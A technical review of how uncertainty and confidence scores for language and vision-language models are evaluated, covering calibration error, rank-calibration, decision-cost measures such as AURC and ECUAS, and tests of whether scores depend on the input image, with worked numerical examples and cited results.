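*Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) compares scaling methods for models that turn questions into database queries. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). For one model, T5-large, min-max scaling gave 0.2, Platt scaling gave 0.121, and isotonic regression, which uses labels to fit the best step function that never decreases, gave 0.117.

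### A worked example

The table shows four cases for a hypothetical test set with five groups of equal size, where all answers in a group have the same score.

| Case | Scores of the groups | Error rates of the groups | AUROC | CPC | ECE of the raw score | ECE after min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
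| Bent | 0.0001, 0.008, 0.06, 0.24, 0.66 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Narrow | 0.45, 0.475, 0.5, 0.525, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.475, 0.5, 0.525, 0.55 | 0.54 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Constant | 0.5 throughout | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.50 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

The bent scores are the straight ones raised to the fourth power. This keeps their order, so the AUROC stays the same. The ECE goes from perfect to very poor, because the middle group now has a score of 0.06 and an error rate of 0.5. But CPC falls only to 0.88, close to UMPIRE's average on real image questions. A CPC around 0.9 can therefore occur even when the relationship between score and error rate is strongly curved.

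The narrow case has a perfect CPC and a perfect ECE, but the score is nearly useless for deciding which answers to reject. CPC measures whether the points lie on a line, regardless of its slope. Min-max scaling then ruins the calibration by stretching the scores from 0.45–0.55 to 0–1. An unlabelled ECE will be low only if the error rates cover most of the range from 0 to 1, so it partly measures discrimination as well as calibration.

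### The constant score

The constant score in the last row equals the base error rate. Lau and colleagues use this example to show that a calibrated score may discriminate poorly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses it to argue that calibration is not enough, because a constant score can't distinguish a question the model answers reliably from one it answers by chance.

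The example also shows that a score can pass the ECE test for easy scaling to a probability (D2b) without being risk-linear. Lau and colleagues correctly describe the D2b formula as a stricter form of risk-linearity. It requires an error rate of *p* at every scaled score *p* from 0 to 1, which is a straight line with b0 = 0 and b1 = 1. But ECE checks this only at the values the score takes, and a constant score takes only one. Its ECE is 0, while its CPC is undefined because a correlation divides by the spread of the scores, which here is zero.

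The published procedure would catch an exactly constant score, because min-max scaling would divide by zero. ECE has no such safeguard when it is computed on stated confidence or any other score that is already a probability. A constant score can then look strong merely because it matches the average, so *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and ECE as a secondary one.

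Matta and colleagues also argue that calibration depends on both the score and the test set. They show that a score calibrated on a whole test set must look miscalibrated on the questions the model gets wrong. This case proves little, because even a score equal to each answer's true risk would look miscalibrated on a subset chosen by outcome. But their broader point is sound. If answers with a score of 0.5 are wrong 70% of the time in medicine and 30% of the time in geography, the score looks calibrated on an equal mixture of the two but is misleading in both. Similarly, a straight-line relationship between score and error rate can result from averaging several groups whose own relationships are curved.

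### What grouping hides

CPC measures correlation across groups of answers, and grouping makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single answers. On VQAv2, UMPIRE has a CPC of 0.945 and EigenScore 0.939. Lau and colleagues also report the correlation without grouping, between each answer's score and its error label (1 for wrong, 0 for right). UMPIRE's figure drops to 0.517, below semantic entropy at 0.522 and EigenScore at 0.530. These differences are about the size of the reported margins of error, so the three are roughly level on this test set. Averaged over the five image sets, UMPIRE leads with 0.486, against 0.444 for semantic entropy and 0.442 for EigenScore.

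An ungrouped correlation of 0.5 is better than it sounds. Each answer is either right or wrong whatever its risk, so even a perfect score can't have a correlation close to 1. In the worked example, the ungrouped correlation is 0.57 in the straight case and 0.07 in the narrow case, while CPC is 1 in both. CPC shows only the shape of the trend, while the ungrouped correlation shows how much the score helps with individual answers.

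Lau and colleagues regard the ungrouped correlation as closer to a test of discrimination. That can't fully explain the difference, since UMPIRE has a higher AUROC than EigenScore on VQAv2. Part of the difference may come from using the highest score to represent each group. This gives the whole top group the score of its most extreme answer, whereas in the ungrouped correlation that answer is one of 15,000.

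### Chance and the size of the groups

With 50 groups, the number of answers in each group varies greatly between test sets. The last column below gives the average CPC expected from a score whose true error rate rises exactly linearly. The figures are calculated for true error rates spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 across the groups; a narrower range would give lower figures.

| Test set | Answers per group | UMPIRE's CPC | Expected CPC of a perfectly linear score |
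|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (everyday pictures) | 300 | 0.945 | 0.99 |
| AdVQA (adversarial questions) | 200 | 0.980 | 0.99 |
| OKVQA (outside knowledge) | 100 | 0.967 | 0.98 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 20 | 0.839 | 0.92 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 9 | 0.802 | 0.84 |

On VQA-RAD, an error rate based on nine answers is so imprecise that even a perfectly linear score would get a CPC little higher than UMPIRE's. UMPIRE's low CPC there is therefore no evidence that the relationship between its score and the error rate is curved. On VQAv2, the groups are large enough that chance has almost no effect, so the relationship must curve somewhere.

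On VQAv2, a variant of UMPIRE that adjusts probabilities for answer length brings the relationship between score and error rate closer to a straight line, raising the CPC from 0.946 to 0.986, but its unlabelled ECE worsens from 0.038 to 0.062. On AdVQA, the same change leaves the CPC at 0.98 and cuts the ECE from 0.042 to 0.019. A straighter line therefore does not guarantee better probabilities after min-max scaling, because their quality depends at least as much on where the line starts and ends.

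Small groups distort ECE differently. ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction, so chance gaps can't cancel out. With 100 answers per group and the same range of error rates, a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.035. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* points out that the number and placement of the groups also affect the result. Using more groups adds noise, while using fewer can hide opposite errors within a group.

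Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that no method can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy without some assumption about the data. Their alternative, rankECE, compares answers whose predicted probabilities are next to each other instead of sorting answers into fixed groups, and they find that it approximates the true ECE better. Lau and colleagues varied the number of groups on 3,000 AdVQA questions and found that UMPIRE stayed ahead with every number they tried, so its lead there does not depend on using 50 groups.

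Random labelling mistakes affect CPC and ECE differently. If one label in ten is flipped, the measured error rate becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × the true one. A straight-line relation between score and error rate stays straight, so CPC changes only through added noise. But the measured error rate no longer matches the score, so the ECE in the straight case rises from 0 to about 0.05, even though the score is still perfectly calibrated.

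### Whether linearity matters once there are labels

With enough labelled answers, a user can straighten any rising curve by replacing each score with the error rate observed at that score. In the worked example, taking the fourth root of the bent scores recovers the straight ones. On this view, linearity is a convenience for people without labels and indicates little about how much information a score contains.

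The results for semantic entropy support this. Its average ECE on the image questions fell from 0.194 with min-max scaling to 0.036 with Platt scaling, and UMPIRE's lead over it shrank from 0.124 to 0.007. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) similarly concludes from mathematics questions that a high ECE before correction doesn't prevent a good correction when labelled data are available.

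The shape still matters if the correction is simple. Platt scaling has only two adjustable numbers, and its S-shaped curve fits some relationships better than others. Fitted to the worked example with unlimited data, it leaves an ECE of 0.02 in the straight case and 0.09 in the bent one. Isotonic regression would remove both errors because its step function can follow any rising curve, but it needs more data to do this reliably. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found it unstable on small sets of labels and got the best results from Platt scaling, but in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* isotonic regression often reduced the ECE most.

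The two methods also differ in how they affect the order of answers. Platt scaling preserves the order as long as the fitted slope is positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found a positive slope in all 22 combinations of model and task it examined, so every threshold on the original confidence had an equivalent threshold on the rescaled confidence that kept the same answers. Isotonic regression creates ties because it gives all answers on the same step of the staircase the same value. In *Pinocchio* (2026), which used 100 labelled examples per model, it lowered the average ECE from 0.096 to 0.063 but introduced ties. A variant in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* avoids ties by requiring the curve to change at every point.

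Collecting a hundred labels takes little effort for many applications, but the labels have to come from the application where the score will be used. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports that corrections learned on one dataset or model transfer unevenly to others, working in one direction but not in the reverse. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that calibration commonly gets worse when the questions change. A score also loses much of its scale when another model has to compute it. Linearity is most useful before anyone has collected labels for a new use, because it lets a user at least compare risks. Even then, a linear relationship found on one set of questions may not hold on the next, and UMPIRE's CPC ranges from 0.70 on video questions to 0.98 on AdVQA.

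### Rank-calibration: requiring only that the error rate rises

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, call a score rank-calibrated if the average quality of the answers falls, by any amount, whenever the score rises. This condition is weaker than linearity but stricter than a high AUROC, which a score can achieve even if the error rate falls as the score rises in a few parts of its range.

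The rank-calibration error (RCE) measures how far an uncertainty score departs from the ideal, in which answer quality falls steadily as the score rises. To compute it, researchers sort answers by score into groups of equal size. For each group, they find the share of other groups with lower scores and the share of other groups whose answers are at least as good on average. If quality falls steadily, the two shares are equal. The RCE is the average absolute difference between them.

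If the second and third groups in the straight case swap error rates, the rates become 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. For the second group, one of the other four groups has a lower score and two have lower error rates, so the two fractions differ by 0.25. For the third group, two have lower scores and one has a lower error rate, so the difference is again 0.25. The difference is zero for the remaining three groups, and the average over all five gives an RCE of 0.10. The bent case has an RCE of 0 because its error rate rises at every step.

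CPC is higher for the swapped groups (0.90) than for the bent curve (0.88), even though the bend is the lesser fault. A user with labels can straighten the curve without changing which answers they accept, but a swap makes them reject some answers that are safer than others they keep. A CPC below 1 does not show which of these faults is present.

Huang and colleagues prove that, when every answer is either right or wrong, a strictly monotone rescaling can turn a score into a calibrated probability if and only if the score is rank-calibrated. They also prove that RCE and ECE can vary independently. For any values a and b above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence score has an RCE of a and an ECE of b. A score that varies at random has an RCE of 0.5, however low its ECE, so RCE detects most uninformative scores that ECE misses. The exception is an exactly constant score, which has an RCE of 0 under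 their definition because it ranks no answers in the wrong order.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that reversals are frequent in programming tasks, and that Platt scaling handles them badly because it assumes one smooth curve. Semantic entropy seems to show something similar in Lau and colleagues' results. On OKVQA it has a slightly better AUROC than length-normalised entropy, 0.709 against 0.695, but a CPC of only 0.288 against 0.719. A bend in the curve can't explain this alone, because the rank correlation, which ignores bends, is also lower, at 0.52 against 0.75. The error rate probably falls as semantic entropy rises over part of its range. UMPIRE keeps its advantage under the weaker requirement that the error rate simply rise with the score. Its rank correlation averages 0.92 over the five image sets, against 0.83 for EigenScore, the next best.

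Huang and colleagues recommend repairing a reversal with histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average quality observed in its group. For semantic entropy on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to TriviaQA, this lowered the RCE from 0.209 to 0.047 with one measure of text overlap and from 0.059 to 0.026 with another. Platt scaling can't repair a reversal, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. Huang and colleagues write that isotonic regression can't either, for the same reason, but this is too strong. With the swapped groups above, isotonic regression would merge the second and third into one group with an error rate of 0.4, which removes the reversal but treats two different levels of risk as one. Histogram binning would keep the groups apart and put them in the right order, raising the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.82. With few labels, however, it may reorder groups because of chance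 differences.

Rank-calibration also works with graded quality, such as the share of words an answer has in common with the reference, so answers don't have to be marked right or wrong. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) compares RCE with two general-purpose measures of whether one quantity rises with another, which can also use graded quality. The comparison covers 180 combinations of model, question source, uncertainty score and quality rating. Like AUROC, the two measures equal 0.5 for random scores.

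### Generated images and sound

When a model produces a picture or a recording, no single output is correct, so the output can only be graded for quality. Lau and colleagues tested UMPIRE on NExT-GPT and AnyGPT, two models that can produce several kinds of output. They gave the models 500 photograph captions from MS-COCO and the test-set captions from AudioCaps, a collection of described sounds. For each caption, they drew ten samples to compute the uncertainty score and generated one output at low temperature to rate.

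The ratings came from two other models, CLIP for images and CLAP for sound. Each represents a caption and an output as lists of numbers in the same space and rates how similar they are. The researchers reversed the ratings, so that higher meant worse, and correlated them with the uncertainty score, just as CPC correlates error rates with the score. UMPIRE had the highest correlation for both kinds of output and both models. The researchers left out semantic entropy because it needs text.

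For images they also included PUNC, which Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues designed for this purpose in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). PUNC has a second model describe the generated picture, then compares the description with the prompt. A poor match counts as uncertainty. This avoids comparing pictures pixel by pixel, which would treat a zebra with its black and white stripes swapped as a very different image.

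UMPIRE's win over PUNC is hard to interpret. PUNC and the CLIP rating both measure how well a picture matches its prompt, which should have favoured PUNC. But Franchi and colleagues tested whether PUNC separates ordinary prompts from unfamiliar, vague or damaged ones, not whether it predicts quality, and their results depended heavily on how they compared the prompt with the description of the picture. Using word overlap, PUNC reached an average AUROC of 0.91 for prompts about microscope images but only 0.34, worse than guessing, for misspelled prompts. Comparing meanings instead raised the second figure to 0.74. Lau and colleagues used word overlap, with LLaVA-1.5-13B writing the descriptions, while the main results of Franchi and colleagues relied on a different model, Molmo. A stronger version of PUNC might have done better.

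CLIP and CLAP rate how well a sample matches its caption, so a picture with a distorted hand can still get a high rating. They may also share some of the generator's weaknesses. If unusual captions lead to both poor ratings and varied samples, the correlation will overstate how well the score detects bad pictures, much as it does when answer length affects both labels and scores. Human ratings would help show whether this is happening.

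Variety is also weaker evidence of error in images than in short answers, because a prompt such as "an image of a dog" allows many different good pictures. Franchi and colleagues try to distinguish vague prompts from unfamiliar ones by comparing the image's description with the prompt. Added details suggest that the prompt was vague, and omitted details suggest that it was unfamiliar to the model. UMPIRE combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number.

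A correlation with quality ratings doesn't give a probability of failure until someone decides which ratings count as failures. That decision can change which score looks best. When Huang and colleagues varied the overlap required for a text answer to count as correct, sequence probability looked worse than the other scores at thresholds below 0.2 and better than all of them above 0.8.

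## Judging ranking and scale together by the cost of decisions

AUROC tests how well a score ranks answers, while CPC and ECE test its scale. Someone who has to accept or reject each answer needs both to be good. In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) argue that separate tests don't show how good the resulting decisions will be, and propose measuring the cost of the decisions directly.

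The idea goes back to *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957), which treated reading worn or smudged print as a decision under uncertainty, where the machine could reject a character instead of guessing. In the simplest version of this model, the cost is 1 when the user accepts a wrong answer, 0 when the user accepts a right one, and g when the answer is rejected, whether or not it was right. If a wrong answer costs a company $20 and having a person answer instead costs $2, g is 0.1.

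Accepting an answer that has probability p of being wrong costs p on average, while rejecting it costs g. The user should therefore reject an answer whenever p is greater than g, which for this company means whenever the risk of error is above 10%. Some users set a limit on errors instead of a rejection cost. *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* proves that their best strategy is also to reject every answer whose risk exceeds some threshold.

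A person or a separate program has to apply this rule, because language models don't seem to apply it themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models still answered almost every question even when the penalty for errors was high enough that they should have declined most.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of answers the user accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The average cost per answer is:

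cost = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × g

The five equal groups in the earlier example have error rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With g = 0.4, a user with the calibrated scores accepts the first two groups. Coverage is 0.4, selective risk is 0.2, and the cost is 0.32. The bent scores put the groups in the same order but understate the risk, so only the last group's score is above 0.4. The user accepts four groups, with a selective risk of 0.4, and the cost is 0.40. Rejecting everything would also cost 0.40, so the bent scores give no benefit here despite their good ranking.

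### Averaging over coverage

Developers often don't know g, which varies between users. The most common workaround is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage as answers are accepted one at a time, from least to most doubtful. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this as the expected selective risk at a randomly chosen coverage. In the example, the selective risk after each group is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which averages 0.3. The bent scores give the same five figures, since AURC depends only on the order of the answers.

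Lau and colleagues report the area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC), which averages the accuracy of the accepted answers rather than their error rate. Their intended user has a small local model and can pass a limited number of questions to a stronger model or a person. AURAC equals one minus AURC, so the two carry the same information, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out.

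Both areas depend heavily on how accurate the model is. A score that orders answers at random has an expected AURAC equal to the model's accuracy. In Lau and colleagues' results, UMPIRE has an AURAC of 96.7% on VQAv2 and 20.7% on VidMME, a set of questions about videos, although its AUROC is fairly similar on the two (0.87 and 0.81). Within each set, the AURACs of the scores they compared differ by only about three points, ranging from 93.5% to 96.7% on VQAv2 and from 17.7% to 20.7% on VidMME. An AURAC averaged over several test sets therefore mostly reflects the model's accuracy. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes a rescaled version, the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

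*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to errors among the most confident answers. An error on the first answer accepted counts towards the selective risk at every level of coverage, including the low levels, where few other answers dilute it. With 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in 500th place.

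In one of their examples, from a standard set of small photographs, the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC. The cause was a handful of confident errors, out of 446 in all, on pictures that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Something similar may explain why, in Lau and colleagues' results on OKVQA, semantic entropy has a slightly higher AUROC than length-normalised entropy but a lower AURAC, at 77.5% against 79.1%.

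Traub and colleagues' alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all answers, not just the accepted ones. It equals:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

With AUGRC, an error in first place counts only about twice as much as one in 500th place, and improving either the accuracy or the AUROC always improves the result. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six sets of images. But AUGRC also ignores scale, so it can't distinguish the calibrated scores from the bent ones.

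### Averaging over rejection costs

Estienne and colleagues average over rejection costs instead of coverage. They call the result ECUAS, for "expected cost for uncertainty augmented systems". Suppose an answer has a score u between 0 and 1, and the user treats it as the probability of error. For every g below u, the user rejects the answer and pays g. For every g from u upwards, the user accepts it and pays 1 if it is wrong and nothing if it is right. The version called ECUAS₁ gives all rejection costs from 0 to 1 equal weight, and doubles the average so that an answer with a score of 1 always costs 1:

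cost if right = 2 × ∫₀ᵘ g dg = u²

cost if wrong = u² + 2 × ∫ᵤ¹ 1 dg = u² + 2(1 − u)

These formulas assume an unlimited number of possible answers. With K possible answers, the average stops at 1 − 1/K, because even a random choice among them is right one time in K. Estienne and colleagues treat K as unlimited for generated text, and find that its exact value hardly matters above about 16.

The cost of a wrong answer can be rewritten as 1 + (1 − u)², which shows that ECUAS₁ is the sum of two familiar measures:

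ECUAS₁ = error rate + Brier score

The Brier score here is (1 − u)² for a wrong answer and u² for a right one. Estienne and colleagues' results fit this identity. For one model, they report an error rate of 0.119, a Brier score of 0.063 and an ECUAS₁ of 0.182. Uncertainty scores compared on the same answers share the same error rate, so ECUAS₁ ranks them exactly as the Brier score does. The two rankings can differ only when the answers differ too.

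If the true probability of error is p, the expected cost of an answer is:

p × [u² + 2(1 − u)] + (1 − p) × u² = 2p − p² + (u − p)²

Only the last term depends on the score, and it is zero when u equals p. A proper scoring rule is a measure whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score is one too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE is not, because a constant score that matches the base error rate brings ECE close to zero.

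The table applies this to three of the earlier cases, all with an error rate of 0.5. The last column gives ECUAS₀, a stricter version explained below.

| Case | AUROC | Brier score | ECUAS₁ | ECUAS₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Bent | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The bent scores lead to worse decisions than the calibrated ones, even though both rank the answers identically. They even lead to worse decisions than a constant score, which can't rank answers at all. Judging the scores this way is right for a user who takes them at face value, but wrong for one who can correct the scale first.

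A system that always gave a wrong answer with an uncertainty score of 1 would have a perfect Brier score of 0, but adding the error rate raises its ECUAS₁ to 1. This matters when developers train a model on the measure, because the Brier score alone could reward wrong answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. This reward equals one minus ECUAS₁. They prove that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability of being right.

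Log loss, another proper scoring rule, would not work in place of the Brier penalty, because a model could sometimes earn more by giving a wrong answer. A model that accurately reported a 50% chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, training with the Brier penalty gave an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% after training on correctness alone. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

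### Heavier penalties for confident errors

The number after ECUAS, n, sets how much weight each rejection cost gets, in proportion to g to the power n − 1. With n = 0 the weight is 1/g, which emphasises low rejection costs, where an error is far more expensive than a rejection. The cost becomes:

cost if right = u

cost if wrong = u − ln u

A wrong answer with a score of 0.01 costs 4.6 under this rule, compared with 1.98 when n = 1. As u approaches zero, this cost grows without limit. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. Large values of n emphasise rejection costs close to 1, where the user accepts nearly everything, so the measure approaches the plain error rate.

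*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula differently. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and declining to answer earns nothing, where t is the lowest confidence at which the user accepts an answer. Averaging the score over all t from 0 to 1 gives one minus ECUAS₀, which is 0 for a system that declines every question.

They used it to test the stated confidence of twelve models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, all twelve had negative scores, so users would have done better to reject every answer than to rely on the stated confidence. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly equal ECEs there (0.681 and 0.688) and nearly equal AURCs (0.75 and 0.74), but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

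Such results depend partly on where confidence is capped. One wrong answer with a stated confidence of exactly 100% would make ECUAS₀ infinite, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which limits the cost of an answer to 9.2. A cap of 99% would halve that limit. For models whose stated confidence is often 100%, the cap may affect the result as much as any difference between their scores.

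### Results on hand-labelled trivia questions

Estienne and colleagues compared three scores on 455 TriviaQA questions: sequence probability, stated confidence, and the probability the model gives to "True" when asked if its own answer is correct. They discarded ambiguous and outdated questions and checked by hand every answer that didn't match a reference exactly. These are some of the results:

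| Model and score | Error rate | AUROC | AURC | ECUAS₁ | ECUAS₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, sequence probability | 0.251 | 0.923 | 0.070 | 0.382 | 0.484 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, stated confidence | 0.308 | 0.744 | 0.149 | 0.557 | 2.352 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, sequence probability | 0.119 | 0.891 | 0.025 | 0.182 | 0.272 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stated confidence | 0.108 | 0.853 | 0.024 | 0.188 | 0.462 |
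| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sequence probability | 0.064 | 0.855 | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stated confidence | 0.059 | 0.743 | 0.016 | 0.113 | 0.503 |

Qwen3.5 9B has the highest AUROC in the table, but it makes about four times as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most users would prefer the Gemini model. Estienne and colleagues say that comparing AUROCs between systems that give different answers is no better than comparing them across test sets. The Gemini model ranks ahead of Qwen on both versions of ECUAS when each model uses sequence probability.

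The two Flash Lite rows have almost the same AURC, but stated confidence has a much higher ECUAS₀ because some of its errors come with very high confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, stated confidence is better when n = 1, though two or three questions could reverse that result, and much worse when n = 0. Qwen3.5 4B's stated confidence has an ECUAS₀ of 2.35, more than twice the cost of rejecting everything, even though the model answers about 70% of the questions correctly.

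Labelling the answers by hand changed the results considerably. Estienne and colleagues also labelled the same answers automatically, by looking for an exact match and then using Gemini 3 Flash to judge the rest. For Ministral 3 8B, the answers used with the first and third scores had an error rate of 36.9% with automatic labels and 23.7% with hand labels. Sequence probability had a lower ECUAS₀ than the "True" probability with automatic labels (0.644 against 0.800), but a higher one with hand labels (0.584 against 0.430).

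For Gemini 2.5 Pro, correcting a net total of about 16 labels cut the ECUAS₀ of stated confidence from 0.465 to 0.185 and moved stated confidence from second place to first. A correct answer with high confidence incurs a very large penalty under n = 0 if someone mislabels it as wrong. The version recommended for high stakes therefore needs careful labels the most. Traub and colleagues distrust AURC for much the same reason.

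### Whether one number is enough

Traub and colleagues object to judging accept-or-reject systems by proper scoring rules, because a change in calibration can hide an improvement in ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that issue commands to other software. It holds that ranking is the crucial property when a model may decline to act, and that Platt scaling can repair poor calibration afterwards.

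This is right for users with enough labelled answers to choose a threshold by experiment. With the bent scores and g = 0.4, they would find that a threshold of about 0.03 leads to the same decisions as the calibrated scores. Estienne and colleagues concede that their measures may not suit such users. But users without labels have to compare the score with g itself, so an error of scale leads directly to bad decisions.

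With labels, one can also find out which property failed. One can report the error rate separately and compute the rest of the cost before and after the best order-preserving correction of the scale. For the bent scores, the total of 0.78 splits into 0.50 for the error rate, 0.17 that remains after correction, and 0.11 for the distorted scale. The constant score's scale needs no correction, so its excess cost over the calibrated scores comes entirely from poor ranking.

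A good result after correction can be misleading. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 labelled answers to correct Llama 3.3's stated confidence on SimpleQA, which raised its result from −2.97 to 0.02. But the model is right only 19% of the time on that benchmark, and stating 19% confidence for every answer would also have given about 0.02. The correction removed the harm without making the score noticeably better at picking out right answers. For another model, 50 to 100 labels gave most of the improvement.

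Scores such as EigenScore and UMPIRE need rescaling before ECUAS can be computed, so the result depends on the rescaling as well as the score. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes min-max scaling as standard practice before computing ECE. Min-max scaling is risky for ECUAS₀ because it gives the least uncertain answer a score of exactly 0, and the cost is infinite if that answer is wrong.

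Entropy can also rank answers in the wrong order, which rescaling can't fix. Estienne and colleagues show that, when answers are simply right or wrong, the best score is one minus the total probability of all wordings that share the answer's meaning. They offer this to explain why scores that group answers by meaning do well, but it supports the grouping more than the use of entropy. Suppose a model gives two meanings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on one question, and on another gives one meaning 0.7 and five others 0.06 each. If these probabilities are accurate, the most probable answer to the first question has a 40% chance of being wrong, against 30% for the second. Yet the second question has the higher entropy, 1.09 against 0.67, so a user who relied on entropy would reject the safer answer first.

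## Coherence with an image: whether the score depends on what the model was shown

AUROC, CPC and the cost of decisions all compare a score with correctness labels. They don't show whether the score depends on the picture, and a model that accepts pictures can answer without using them much. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, give the example of a model asked the colour of a blue orange in a picture. The model may confidently answer "orange" because text about oranges leads it to expect that colour.

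Researchers call such expectations language priors. They make many answers right, since most oranges are orange. When the picture contradicts the expectation, the answer is wrong, but the model still gives "orange" a high probability and may repeat it in every sample. Scores based on token probabilities or repeated sampling would then indicate little doubt.

An uncertainty score that is coherent with the input should be higher for the answer "orange" when the image shows a blue orange than when it shows an ordinary one.

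### Removing the picture after the model has answered

Lau and colleagues tested coherence on 3,000 VQAv2 questions. The model first answered each question with the picture present. The researchers then ran the same questions and sampled answers through the model again with random noise added to the picture, with a black picture, and with no picture. Each time, they recomputed every score from the new token probabilities and activations. The correctness labels stayed the same because the answers did. If a score uses the picture, its AUROC should fall with noise and fall further when the picture is black or missing.

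The AUROC of UMPIRE and length-normalised entropy fell clearly, and that of semantic entropy fell less. EigenScore's AUROC hardly changed, even with no image.

How each score is computed explains most of this. Token probabilities depend on the whole input, so scores that use them, including UMPIRE, change with the picture. Semantic entropy uses them too, but a second language model groups the answers by reading only text, so the groups stay the same and only their weights change. The discrete variant counts the answers in each group, so it could not change. EigenScore depends on how far apart the activation vectors of the answers lie. If some answers are "red" and others "blue", their vectors probably stay about as far apart without the picture as with it. Lau and colleagues suggest much the same explanation.

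EigenScore still depends on the picture, because the model sampled its answers with the picture present. A clear photograph of a red bus might produce fifty answers of "red", while an unclear one produces a mixture of colours. The spread of the answers therefore reflects how well the model could make out the bus, and removing the picture afterwards doesn't remove that information. This is how EigenScore can rank answers well and still be almost unaffected by the test. The test checks only whether a score uses the picture again after the answers have been generated.

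Using the picture a second time doesn't necessarily help with the blue orange. If the model gives "orange" a high probability with the picture as input, a score based on that probability will indicate little doubt, no matter how much that probability would change without the picture.

A fall in AUROC is also ambiguous, because a black rectangle is an unusual input and may disturb the probabilities for reasons unrelated to how well the answer fits the image. Hoche and colleagues controlled for this in a small experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using questions about radiology images from VQA-RAD. They kept the answers fixed and used the average token probability to predict which were right. The AUROC was 0.687 with the whole image, 0.629 when they hid a random tenth of it, and 0.569 when they hid the tenth that the model drew on most. The same amount was hidden in both cases, so the additional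 fall suggests that the probabilities depend on particular parts of the image.

A score can depend on the picture without being coherent with it. *FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) combines the spread of sampled answers with an estimate of how ambiguous the picture and the question are. This estimate is computed from numerical representations of both, without using the answer, so it can change with the picture but is the same whether the model answers "blue" or "orange". A more direct test of coherence would keep the answer and replace the picture with another clear one. For example, replacing a picture of a blue orange with one of an ordinary orange should raise the uncertainty score of "blue".

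### Letting the answers change with the picture

In a second test, Lau and colleagues had the model answer again using the damaged picture. This tests how well a score works when the model receives a poor image, as it might from a camera with a dirty lens. A fall in AUROC is a bad sign here, although it was the desired result in the first test.

| Score | AUROC, clear picture | AUROC, noisy picture | Average score, clear | Average score, noisy | Average score, black |
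|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.784 | 0.678 | 0.078 | 0.097 | 0.095 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.329 | 0.399 | 0.443 |
| EigenScore | 0.863 | 0.795 | −7.608 | −7.523 | −7.395 |
| UMPIRE | 0.876 | 0.804 | 0.886 | 5.298 | 7.209 |

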